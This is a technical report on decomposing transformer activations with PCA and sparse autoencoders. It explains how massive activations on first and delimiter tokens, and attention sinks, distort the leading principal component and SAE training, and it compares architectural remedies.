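# Sparse dictionary decomposition of neural network activations and its sensitivity to outlier tokens

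## How activations are decomposed into features

Sparse dictionary decomposition is a group of methods for describing the internal state of a neural network. Each method takes the vectors that a network computes while processing an input and writes each one as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, called the dictionary. Researchers who study how trained networks work hope that individual directions will correspond to things a person can name, such as French text or the inside of a quotation. In most language models, though, a handful of tokens produce vectors far larger than the rest. Because of the objective that the methods share, these tokens can change both the directions that the methods return and the scores that the results receive.

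### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector's value for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

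Reading those numbers one at a time rarely helps. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the residual stream as a representation whose coordinate axes have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons inside a layer are different because an activation function acts on each one separately. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

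Elhage and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but exponentially many that are almost orthogonal. If only a few concepts are present on any one token, the overlaps between their directions cause little interference. They trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic properties into two dimensions. When the properties were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

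Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition on their own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that orthogonal directions also produce polysemantic neurons when they are not aligned with the neuron axes. Its criteria for superposition are therefore that the directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover each value. The type of decoder matters because when two sparse values share a single dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) approaches perfect recovery as the values become sparser.

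Researchers use "feature" both for what a network represents and for what a method extracts from it. In this report, "concept" means something the network represents, and "feature" means one direction in a learned dictionary together with its coefficient. Experiments are needed to determine whether features match concepts.

### One objective, three restrictions

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation over a data set. The methods all approximate $x$ by the mean plus a weighted sum of directions:

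$$x \approx \bar{x} + Dz = \bar{x} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

The $m$ columns $d_j$ of the matrix $D$ form the dictionary. The vector $z$, the code, holds the coefficients for this one token. Fitting the model to $N$ tokens means choosing a dictionary and $N$ codes that make the mean squared error small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}-Dz_i\rVert^2 .$$

Any $d$ linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation exactly, so reconstruction alone does not determine which directions to choose. The methods differ in the condition they add.

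Principal component analysis (PCA) requires its directions to be orthogonal and uses few of them. Its exact solution is the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, ordered by the variance along each. The first eigenvector, PC1, is the direction along which the centred activations vary most. The first $k$ eigenvectors together give the smallest squared error that any $k$ directions can reach when every token may use all of them. The code is the dot product of the centred activation with each direction, so almost every coefficient is nonzero on almost every token. Shi and colleagues go beyond PCA because it returns at most $d$ directions, too few to give each concept its own in a layer in superposition.

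Sparse dictionary learning drops the orthogonality constraint and lets $m$ exceed $d$, but requires most entries of each code to be zero. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, writes the standard objective as squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\lVert z\rVert_1$, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The codes must be nonnegative and the directions must have unit length. Each token's code is a free variable. The problem has no closed-form solution, so the classical algorithms alternate between searching for a sparse code for each token with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

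Sparse dictionary decomposition is much older than its use on language models. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trace it to Mallat and Zhang, who in 1993 represented signals using a dictionary with more entries than dimensions, and to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 learned the dictionary from natural images. K-SVD (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) updates the dictionary one direction at a time. It takes the data points that use a direction, then refits the direction and its coefficients together to the part of those points that the other directions don't explain. In 2021, Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, brought dictionary learning to transformer activations.

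A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search for codes with a formula. A small network, the encoder, computes the code in one pass, and a second linear map, the decoder, turns the code back into an activation:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+b .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that makes the code sparse, and the bias $b$ stands in for the mean, centring the input and shifting the output back. Gradient descent trains both matrices and both biases. Dorrell describes this as the same dictionary problem with the added constraint that a single linear map and a simple nonlinearity must produce every code.

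The constraint makes training on billions of tokens practical, and there is also a theoretical argument for it. Shi and colleagues report the reasoning that if finding a code takes an iterative search, the network's next layer, which is itself a linear map and a nonlinearity, might not be able to use that code. Nobody has tested this directly. One result on synthetic data suggests that a stronger search does not always find better features. Encoders that picked features one after another in a greedy search reconstructed the data well but scored poorly on feature benchmarks, because they lowered the error by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, without recovering the directions themselves.

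### The same data, two sets of directions

Suppose activations are two-dimensional and take four equally common values: $(4,3)$, $(4,-3)$, $(-4,3)$ and $(-4,-3)$. The mean is zero, the variance is 16 along the horizontal axis and 9 along the vertical, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. PCA therefore returns the horizontal axis as the first component, with 16/25 (64%) of the variance, and the vertical axis as the second. If each activation can use only one coefficient, PCA projects every point onto the horizontal axis and loses 36% of the variance.

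A sparse dictionary with four directions and one active coefficient per token does better. With the centre fixed at the mean, it returns the directions $(0.8,0.6)$, $(0.8,-0.6)$, $(-0.8,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,-0.6)$, gives each token a coefficient of 5 on its own direction, and reconstructs every token exactly. None of the four directions is a principal component, and the nearest is 37 degrees from PC1. They form two opposed pairs, the same arrangement that appeared in the toy networks.

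If the four kinds of token are French text, computer code, dates and surnames, the sparse decomposition is the useful one, because PC1 groups French and code on one side only because their variance adds up. But the same four points could come from two independent binary features, one varying horizontally and the other vertically. PCA would then have found the two features, while the sparse dictionary would have found their four combinations. The data are consistent with both interpretations. Dictionary methods assume that the network stores information sparsely, and they produce a sparse decomposition whether or not that assumption is true.

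### Rules for sparsity

The example also shows that the nonlinearity has to remove more than the negative outputs. If the encoder's rows equal the four dictionary directions and its biases are zero, the input $(4,3)$ produces 5, 1.4, −1.4 and −5 before the nonlinearity. A plain ReLU removes the two negative numbers but keeps the false 1.4, so the reconstruction is $(5.12, 2.16)$ instead of $(4,3)$. Current designs use different methods to remove false activations like this one.

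The earliest SAEs for language models keep the ReLU and add an $\ell_1$ penalty, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, to the squared error. A lower encoder bias can then set the false coefficient to zero, but it also reduces the true one, from 5 to 3.6 if the weights stay the same. The penalty itself also shrinks true coefficients, because it grows with their size. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives the simplest case, in which a single feature has a true value of 1, $\lambda=1$, and the loss is lowest at a coefficient of one half. The dictionary directions must also have a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the coefficients tiny and the directions long to compensate.

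TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients on each token and sets the others to zero. The researcher controls the number of active features directly by choosing $k$, so no penalty is needed. In the example, $k=1$ keeps the 5 and drops the 1.4.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the same cut to a whole batch of $n$ tokens, keeping the $n\times k$ largest coefficients. Tokens still use $k$ coefficients on average, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens had one active feature and others had more than 80, and that the cluster at the low end consisted of beginning-of-sequence tokens.

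JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged, so any threshold between 1.4 and 5 solves the example. The loss directly penalizes the number of active features. The gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) estimates a gradient from the coefficients close to the threshold.

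Gated SAEs split the encoder into two paths. One path determines which features are active, and the other estimates their size. The $\ell_1$ penalty applies only to the first path. If the two paths share their weights up to a rescaling, the encoder has the same form as a JumpReLU encoder.

In published comparisons, the newer rules reconstruct activations better than ReLU with $\ell_1$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that they needed about half as many active features as ReLU SAEs for comparable accuracy. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B. But human raters found features from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs about equally interpretable. All of this assumes that $k$ is well below $d$. In GPT-2 small, where $d=768$, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs tend towards solutions with many constantly active features,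 much like principal components, from about $k=256$ and clearly at $k=512$.

Training often produces dead features, which never activate on any input. Because they are always zero, they get no gradient and stay dead. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary die. Their remedy, AuxK, is now the usual one. It has dead features (typically the 512 with the largest values) try to reconstruct the error $x-\hat{x}$ left by the live features, and adds their reconstruction error to the loss with a small weight such as 1/32. Together with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, this left only 7% of features dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. However, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports models in which at least 75% of features stayed dead even with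 AuxK, and traces the cause to the activations themselves.

### Measures of a good dictionary

Sparsity has a simple measure, the mean number of active features per token, which papers write as $L_0$. For accuracy the standard choice is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a method that always returns the mean. Some papers call it normalised mean squared error, or report variance explained, which is 1 − FVU. A variant, content FVU, leaves out the part of the activation along the first principal component (PC1).

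To test whether the reconstructions still work inside the network, researchers run the model on text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and record the rise in the model's prediction loss. Many papers divide this rise by the rise from setting the activations to zero, and report one minus that ratio as the "loss recovered". Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE has a loss recovered of 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

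Researchers commonly rank individual features by zero-ablation importance. They set one feature's coefficient to zero, leave the rest of the reconstruction unchanged, and measure how much the prediction loss rises compared with the intact reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that removing one feature in GPT-2 can raise perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss, by 17%.

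The last measure is reproducibility. SAE training starts from random weights and its loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Features have no fixed order, so they must be paired before two dictionaries can be compared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) pair them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They count a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

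Delisle and Tan use a looser rule. They compare only decoder directions, match each feature to the closest one anywhere in the other dictionary, and let several features share a match. The choice seems to matter little, since Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same fraction of shared features with closest matches as with one-to-one pairs. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.04, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

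These numbers do not establish that a feature is a concept. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known true directions in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the directions in the same setting, and the test differed from a language model because its directions were random and its features were all equally frequent. Even so, the test shows that a low FVU can't be taken as evidence that the directions are correct.

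### Squared error counts tokens by distance

PCA, classical dictionary learning and SAEs differ in their dictionaries and codes, but they all minimise squared error. That choice carries an implicit weighting. Write $r_i=\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert$ for a token's distance from the mean, and $e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2/r_i^2$ for its error relative to that distance. Then FVU is a weighted average:

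$$\text{FVU}=\sum_i \omega_i\, e_i,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{r_i^2}{\sum_j r_j^2}.$$

A token twice as far from the mean as another counts four times as much in both the score and the training loss. In the four-point example, every token lies at distance 5, so all count equally, but real activations are less even. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token of a text has a residual-stream norm more than ten times that of the other positions. In a 64-token passage, the length Gao and colleagues trained on, a token ten times as far from the mean as each of the other 63 accounts for 100 of the 163 units of squared distance, or 61% of the total.

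Squared-error loss also weights each direction by the variance along it, regardless of how much the network uses that direction. In a case study that Shi and colleagues summarise, Braun and colleagues found that an SAE trained with this loss had 593 features clustered around a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output and later activations had two there. When they replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first, the network's output barely changed.

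Without some form of rescaling, a token 100 times as far from the mean as a typical token counts as much in the training objective as 10,000 typical tokens. Gao and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every activation to the same norm before training, and they believe one of the main effects is to reduce the importance of the first position.

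## Outlier tokens, outlier dimensions and constant offsets

Tokens far from the mean count heavily in the squared error. Researchers use "outlier" for at least three patterns, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few dimensions on a few tokens. A constant offset is a large value in some dimensions that barely changes from token to token. The third pattern is variation in norm among ordinary tokens, some of which have norms a few times larger than others.

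### Telling the patterns apart

Let $x_{t,j}$ be the value of dimension $j$ on token $t$, and let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be its mean and standard deviation over all tokens. A dimension has a constant offset when $|\mu_j|$ is much larger than $\sigma_j$. A massive activation is an entry $x_{t,j}$ that is orders of magnitude larger than typical entries, and it raises $\sigma_j$ much more than $\mu_j$. The heavy tail is the spread of the norms $\lVert x_t\rVert$ among tokens without massive activations.

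Suppose a dimension has a value near 50 on each of 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1. This is a constant offset, and subtracting the mean removes it. Now suppose the dimension is 3,000 on 14 tokens and close to 0 on the other 986. The mean is 42, almost as large as before, but the standard deviation is about 352. Subtracting the mean turns 3,000 into 2,958 and moves the 986 ordinary tokens to about −42, so the outliers are still about 3,000 above the other tokens.

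| | Massive activation | Constant offset | Heavy tail of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | A few | All | Many, by degrees |
| Dimensions affected | A few | A few | None in particular |
| Effect of subtracting the mean | Almost none | Removes it | Almost none |
| Effect of rescaling every token to the same norm | Removes the extra weight but keeps the unusual direction | Does not remove it | Removes it |

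*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of massive activations that recur across models and prompts. The activations appear only in the middle layers, on a few tokens and in a few dimensions. The values in those dimensions become large together, and the ratios between them stay almost fixed, so the massive activations of different tokens all point in nearly the same direction.

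Constant offsets are most prominent outside language models. Simon and colleagues found them in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3, where a few dimensions are far larger than the rest on every input. They also found that the scale of activations varies between tokens, most of all in vision transformers. They normalise each token before measuring the offsets so that this variation doesn't hide them.

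In at least one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, a gap in norm separates massive activations from the other tokens, so the line between massive activations and a heavy tail is not arbitrary. Delisle and Tan filtered this model's activations with cut-offs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layer 7 all three cut-offs removed 0.80% of tokens, and at layer 18 all three removed 0.82%, so hardly any token lay between 5 and 20 times the median. The gap is smaller near the end of the network. At layer 30 the two lower cut-offs still removed 0.82%, but the highest removed nothing.

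### GPT-2 has outliers but almost no offset

Simon and colleagues measure the size of the constant offset with $\gamma$, which compares the activation mean with the variation around it. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, compared with about 15 for AlphaFold3, so by this measure it looks like one of the easiest models to decompose. However, Delisle and Tan found that 1.40% of tokens in a middle layer of GPT-2 had norms above a cut-off of 752, and that these tokens dominated the variance.

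Almost all of the outliers are first tokens. About 1.3% of the tokens in this data come first in a passage, and leaving them out lowers PC1's share of the variance from 96.7% to 3.9%. As a rough estimate from the errors that Delisle and Tan report, the outliers lie about 3,000 units from the other tokens along PC1, while an ordinary token typically lies about 64 units from the mean in all the other directions combined. The example with 14 tokens at 3,000 is therefore close to the real GPT-2.

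The two assessments differ because Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm before they compute $\gamma$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's activations and rescales the result, which gives every token the same norm. The 1.4% of tokens that supply nearly all of the variance before LayerNorm therefore supply only 1.4% of the total squared norm after it. A researcher who checks $\gamma$ on normalised activations and then trains an SAE on the raw ones will miss GPT-2's outliers.

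### How a massive activation forms

Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Sun and colleagues traced the largest values in the residual stream through both kinds of block in Llama and Qwen models. These values rise abruptly, stay level through most of the network and fall abruptly near the end.

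One or two early feed-forward blocks cause the rise. It happens in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B, the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B, and the fourth and fifth of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Before that point, the future outliers have ordinary magnitudes. The large values persist because later blocks only add to the residual stream, and their additions to the affected dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the existing values. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the large values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

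In these models the feed-forward block has the form

$$\text{FFN}(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where $h$ is the normalised activation and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. Since the block multiplies two linear functions of $h$, its output can grow with the square of its input. For an affected dimension $k$, Sun and colleagues approximate the output as

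$$\text{FFN}(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

with a large number $\lambda_k$ and a unit vector $s$ that is almost the same for all affected dimensions. A token whose activation aligns with $s$ sets off all of them at once. The numbers $\lambda_k$ fix the ratios between them, and most tokens have almost no component along $s$, which is why so few become outliers.

In a language model, first tokens align with $s$ because they can attend only to themselves, while later tokens can also attend to the tokens before them. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token of every text, and this map moves the activation towards $s$. The identity of the token hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary entry in first position in seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of entries developed massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters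 from scripts with little training data.

Full stops, line breaks and other delimiters become outliers in a similar way. Their embeddings align with the scaling factors of the first normalisation steps, so they come out of those steps unusually large. In many early attention heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, whatever text comes before them, so they pass through nearly the same fixed map as a first token.

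### From massive activation to attention sink

Attention blocks do not read the residual stream directly. In most current language models a normalisation step comes first, usually RMSNorm, which computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. Take a token with $d=4{,}096$, one entry of 1,000 and all the others of size 1. Leaving the learned factors aside, normalisation turns the large entry into about 63.9 and the others into about 0.06. A second token with the same large entry and unrelated small ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0.996 with the first. The step that was supposed to tame the extreme value has also erased nearly everything that distinguished the two tokens.

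An attention head determines how much attention each earlier token receives by comparing the current token's query vector with the earlier tokens' key vectors. Keys are linear functions of the normalised activations, so outlier tokens all have almost the same key, in every text. Sun and colleagues found that in some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. These heads send much of their attention to the outlier regardless of its meaning, making it an attention sink.

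Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is useful to it. Sun and colleagues argue that an attention sink lets such a head contribute little, and that this mostly helps heads that attend to nearby tokens. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the baseline, 46% of heads counted as sink heads and the largest activation was 3,818. When they computed the training loss only on positions after the first 1,024, the share of sink heads fell to 13%, as expected if sinks serve short contexts, but the largest activation rose to 38,470. Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, but the size of one does not determine the size of the other.

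### Where the accounts disagree

Two other papers from 2026 locate the trigger elsewhere. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to one layer, in which RMSNorm and the feed-forward block act together. At this layer, the first token's activation is concentrated in the dimensions where RMSNorm's learned factors are largest, so it leaves RMSNorm much larger than other tokens' activations. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Shi and colleagues regard the feed-forward block as the main driver and RMSNorm as a control on the final size.

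Part of the difference from Sun and colleagues arises because they fold RMSNorm's learned factors into the weight matrix that follows. This leaves the network's output unchanged but counts the factors as part of the feed-forward block.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to a single input dimension, whose position is fixed for each model. In Llama-3.2-1B it is dimension 894 of the input to the second layer's feed-forward block. In one five-token test sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that dimension, while the other four had values between −0.8 and 1.0. The first token's entries in all other dimensions were below 2 in absolute value.

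To test whether the dimension causes the effect, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors that corresponded to no text. The output contained massive activations when they moved a vector's largest entry to dimension 894, but not when they moved it to dimension 0 or 1,742. Across the random distributions they tried, a larger entry gave a larger output, with peaks from about 40 to about 400. They confirmed that such a dimension exists in six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

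Mao and colleagues object directly to Sun and colleagues' formula with $\lambda_k$ and $s$. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged on outlier tokens, but Mao and colleagues find this approximately true in only one of their six models. In their own derivation, a single input dimension grows without limit. SiLU then passes the internal neurons with positive gates and shuts off those with negative gates, and the output still grows with the square of the input.

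In Llama-3.2-1B, one internal neuron accounts for 99.98% of the combined squared strength in that limit. If its gate is strongly positive, SiLU does leave the gate value almost unchanged, and both derivations give nearly the same output. So the objection weakens the general derivation more than it weakens the description of a quadratic amplifier with one trigger direction. A single input dimension is a special case of such a direction.

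Massive activations don't always arise in a single layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, they take two. When Sun and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers or with more attention, massive activations still appeared, but they built up gradually and reached only about 650. With an ungated feed-forward block similar to GPT-2's, they rose suddenly, as in the baseline, and peaked at 3,369.

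The papers also differ on what to do about sinks. Shi and colleagues think sinks serve a purpose and should be weakened, not removed. They mask some dimensions with large RMSNorm factors in the attention inputs after the critical layer. Doing this to a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without further training, raised accuracy on five benchmarks by less than one percentage point each. Sun and colleagues found that models trained without sinks do about as well as models with them. The two findings are compatible, because a network trained with sinks may depend on them even if another network could learn to do without them.

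### Deleting the dominant direction

If massive activations were a by-product that the model ignores, researchers could delete them before decomposing anything. Delisle and Tan tested this at a middle layer of eight models. They set every token's coordinate along PC1 to its average over a separate set of texts, let the model continue from there and measured its prediction loss. In another condition they used the average for the token's position in the passage, so that first tokens received the average of first tokens. Five of the models show the range of results:

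| Model | Unedited loss | PC1 set to overall mean | PC1 set to mean at each position | Random direction set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.76 |

Setting PC1 to its overall mean multiplies perplexity by about 350 in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 2.2 in GPT-2, while doing the same to a random direction makes almost no difference. Setting PC1 to its mean at each position barely raises perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, because the outlier is on the first token and has nearly the same value in every text, so the mean reproduces it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, later tokens can also have massive activations, depending on whether they are delimiters, and a mean for each position can't reproduce these.

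The overall-mean test sets a coordinate to its mean, which removes the spike from the outliers but also gives every ordinary token a small share of it, as in the earlier example. If the outliers have roughly equal values along PC1, the errors that Delisle and Tan report imply that ordinary tokens shift by about 40 units in GPT-2 and about 280 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In both models, ordinary tokens typically lie only about 65 units from the mean in all other directions combined. Some of the damage in this test may therefore come from making ordinary tokens resemble outliers.

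A second experiment avoids most of this problem by intervening where the spike arises. Delisle and Tan took the two earlier feed-forward blocks with the largest output along PC1 and removed that component from one block at a time. In Qwen-2.5-7B these were the fourth and fifth layers, the same two that Sun and colleagues identified. Editing the fourth raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11, and editing the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised it from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the original PC1 coordinate at the middle layer still left the loss at 10.38 in Qwen and 10.82 in Llama, so layers between the edit and the restoration must already have depended on the value.

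In GPT-2, by contrast, removing the PC1 component from the output of either of its two strongest blocks left the loss no worse than before, at 3.91 in one case and 3.93 in the other. Other blocks may compensate for the missing component, or GPT-2 may not depend on it. The evidence that models depend on these values is strong for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and weaker for GPT-2.

A model can depend on PC1 even if PC1 stores little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on activations averaged over a passage, for four tasks such as sentiment and news topic. On GPT-2, the classifiers averaged 80.0% accuracy with the full activations, 80.0% without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone, which is little better than guessing. The corresponding figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 86.2%, 86.3% and 39%.

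### High-norm patches and registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Some of these models develop outliers too, even though images have no delimiters. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, Darcet and colleagues found in 2024 that the outliers are background patches, which the model reuses for internal computation. Their remedy was to train the model with extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The model can then store its intermediate results in the registers instead of in the patch tokens.

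Jiang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained without registers can also benefit from them. They found the neurons that produce the high-norm patches and, when running the model, redirected those neurons' output to an added token without changing the network's weights.

Delisle and Tan measured both methods on DINOv2-base, a vision model trained on images without labels. In the original model, the largest patch norm was 57 times the median. In a version trained with four registers, it was 1.7 times the median, which suggests that the ordinary tail is short without the massive activations. Redirecting 50 neurons in the original model lowered the ratio to 2.3, but redirecting two lowered it only to 18.6.

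Registers move the extreme values out of the patch tokens and into the register tokens, but the model still performs the computation that produces them. Researchers who want to decompose the patch activations can easily exclude the register tokens. They can exclude a language model's first token just as easily, but massive activations also occur on delimiters, and excluding those would leave out part of the text.

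### Architectures that avoid the outliers

Massive activations depend on design choices that a developer can change before training. Most current language models normalise the input of each block but not its output, an arrangement called pre-norm, so nothing limits how large a value a block can add to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues trained variants of their 7-billion-parameter baseline on 100 billion tokens each and compared the results:

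| Variant | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalisation before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per head, computed from the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
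| Gate per dimension, computed from the current activation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per head, same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Normalising a block's output as well as its input limits how much the block can add and reduces the largest activation by a factor of seven. DynamicTanh squeezes each number into a fixed range separately, so a huge entry no longer shrinks the others and producing one has no benefit. Attention sinks remain in both cases, so they can form without massive activations.

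Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes both. It multiplies the output of attention by numbers between zero and one, computed from the current activation. The gate can then switch off a head that has nothing to contribute, so the head's surplus attention no longer has to go to a sink. Sinks remain when the gate is the same for every input, because such a gate can't switch a head off only when it isn't useful.

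Another approach changes the attention weights themselves. If $s_i$ is a head's score for token $i$, the usual weight is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all available tokens. Adding a constant $c$ to the denominator gives

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{c+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights can now sum to less than one, and when all scores are low, the head attends to almost nothing. Softmax-off-by-one sets $c=1$, while a learned sink term makes $c$ trainable. Sun and colleagues mention softmax-off-by-one as a proposed remedy but do not include it in their comparison.

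None of the variants in the table noticeably reduced accuracy. How they would affect SAEs is less clear, because Sun and colleagues report the largest activation but not its share of the variance. Gemma 2 is a reason for caution, because it normalises both the input and the output of each block, yet its two versions still have PC1 shares of 70% and 78%, the lowest among the ten language models that Delisle and Tan compared. Massive activations also remain common in open models. Sun and colleagues found them in every Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 model they examined, and Mao and colleagues found them in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

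## How a few extreme tokens fix the leading principal component

In a middle layer of GPT-2, the 1.4% of tokens with massive activations are enough to make PC1 account for 97% of the variance. We can calculate how few such tokens this takes and how far they must lie from the rest.

### The variance that outliers add

Suppose the ordinary tokens have mean zero and total variance 1, so that they typically lie one unit from their mean. A fraction $p$ of all tokens are outliers, and each of them sits at distance $M$ along the same unit direction $u$. The outliers pull the overall mean to $pM$ along $u$. Ordinary tokens now lie $pM$ from the mean in this direction and outliers lie $(1-p)M$ from it, so the gap between the two groups adds a variance of

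$$(1-p)(pM)^2+p\big((1-p)M\big)^2=p(1-p)M^2 .$$

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the ordinary tokens, the covariance of the whole sample is

$$C=(1-p)\,\Sigma+p(1-p)M^2\,uu^\top .$$

The outliers add a single term, and all of it lies along $u$. Leaving aside the little variance that ordinary tokens have in that direction, the share of the total along $u$ is

$$w\approx\frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2+(1-p)}=\frac{pM^2}{1+pM^2}.$$

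With $p=1\%$ and $M=50$, the outliers add 24.75 units of variance along $u$, while the ordinary tokens contribute 0.99 across all directions combined. The direction $u$ therefore accounts for about 96% of the total variance.

Much smaller distances are enough to change the leading component. Suppose the largest component among the ordinary tokens accounts for 4% of their variance and is orthogonal to $u$. The outlier direction becomes the leading component once $pM^2$ exceeds 0.04, which for $p=1\%$ means any $M$ above 2.

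| Distance $M$ of the outliers (1% of tokens) | Share of variance along $u$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 100 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the outliers share a direction. If the same 1% of tokens lay 50 units out in random directions of a 768-dimensional space, they would add the same 24.75 units of variance, but each direction would receive only about 0.03 units. This is why a heavy tail of norms affects PC1 less than massive activations, which nearly all point the same way.

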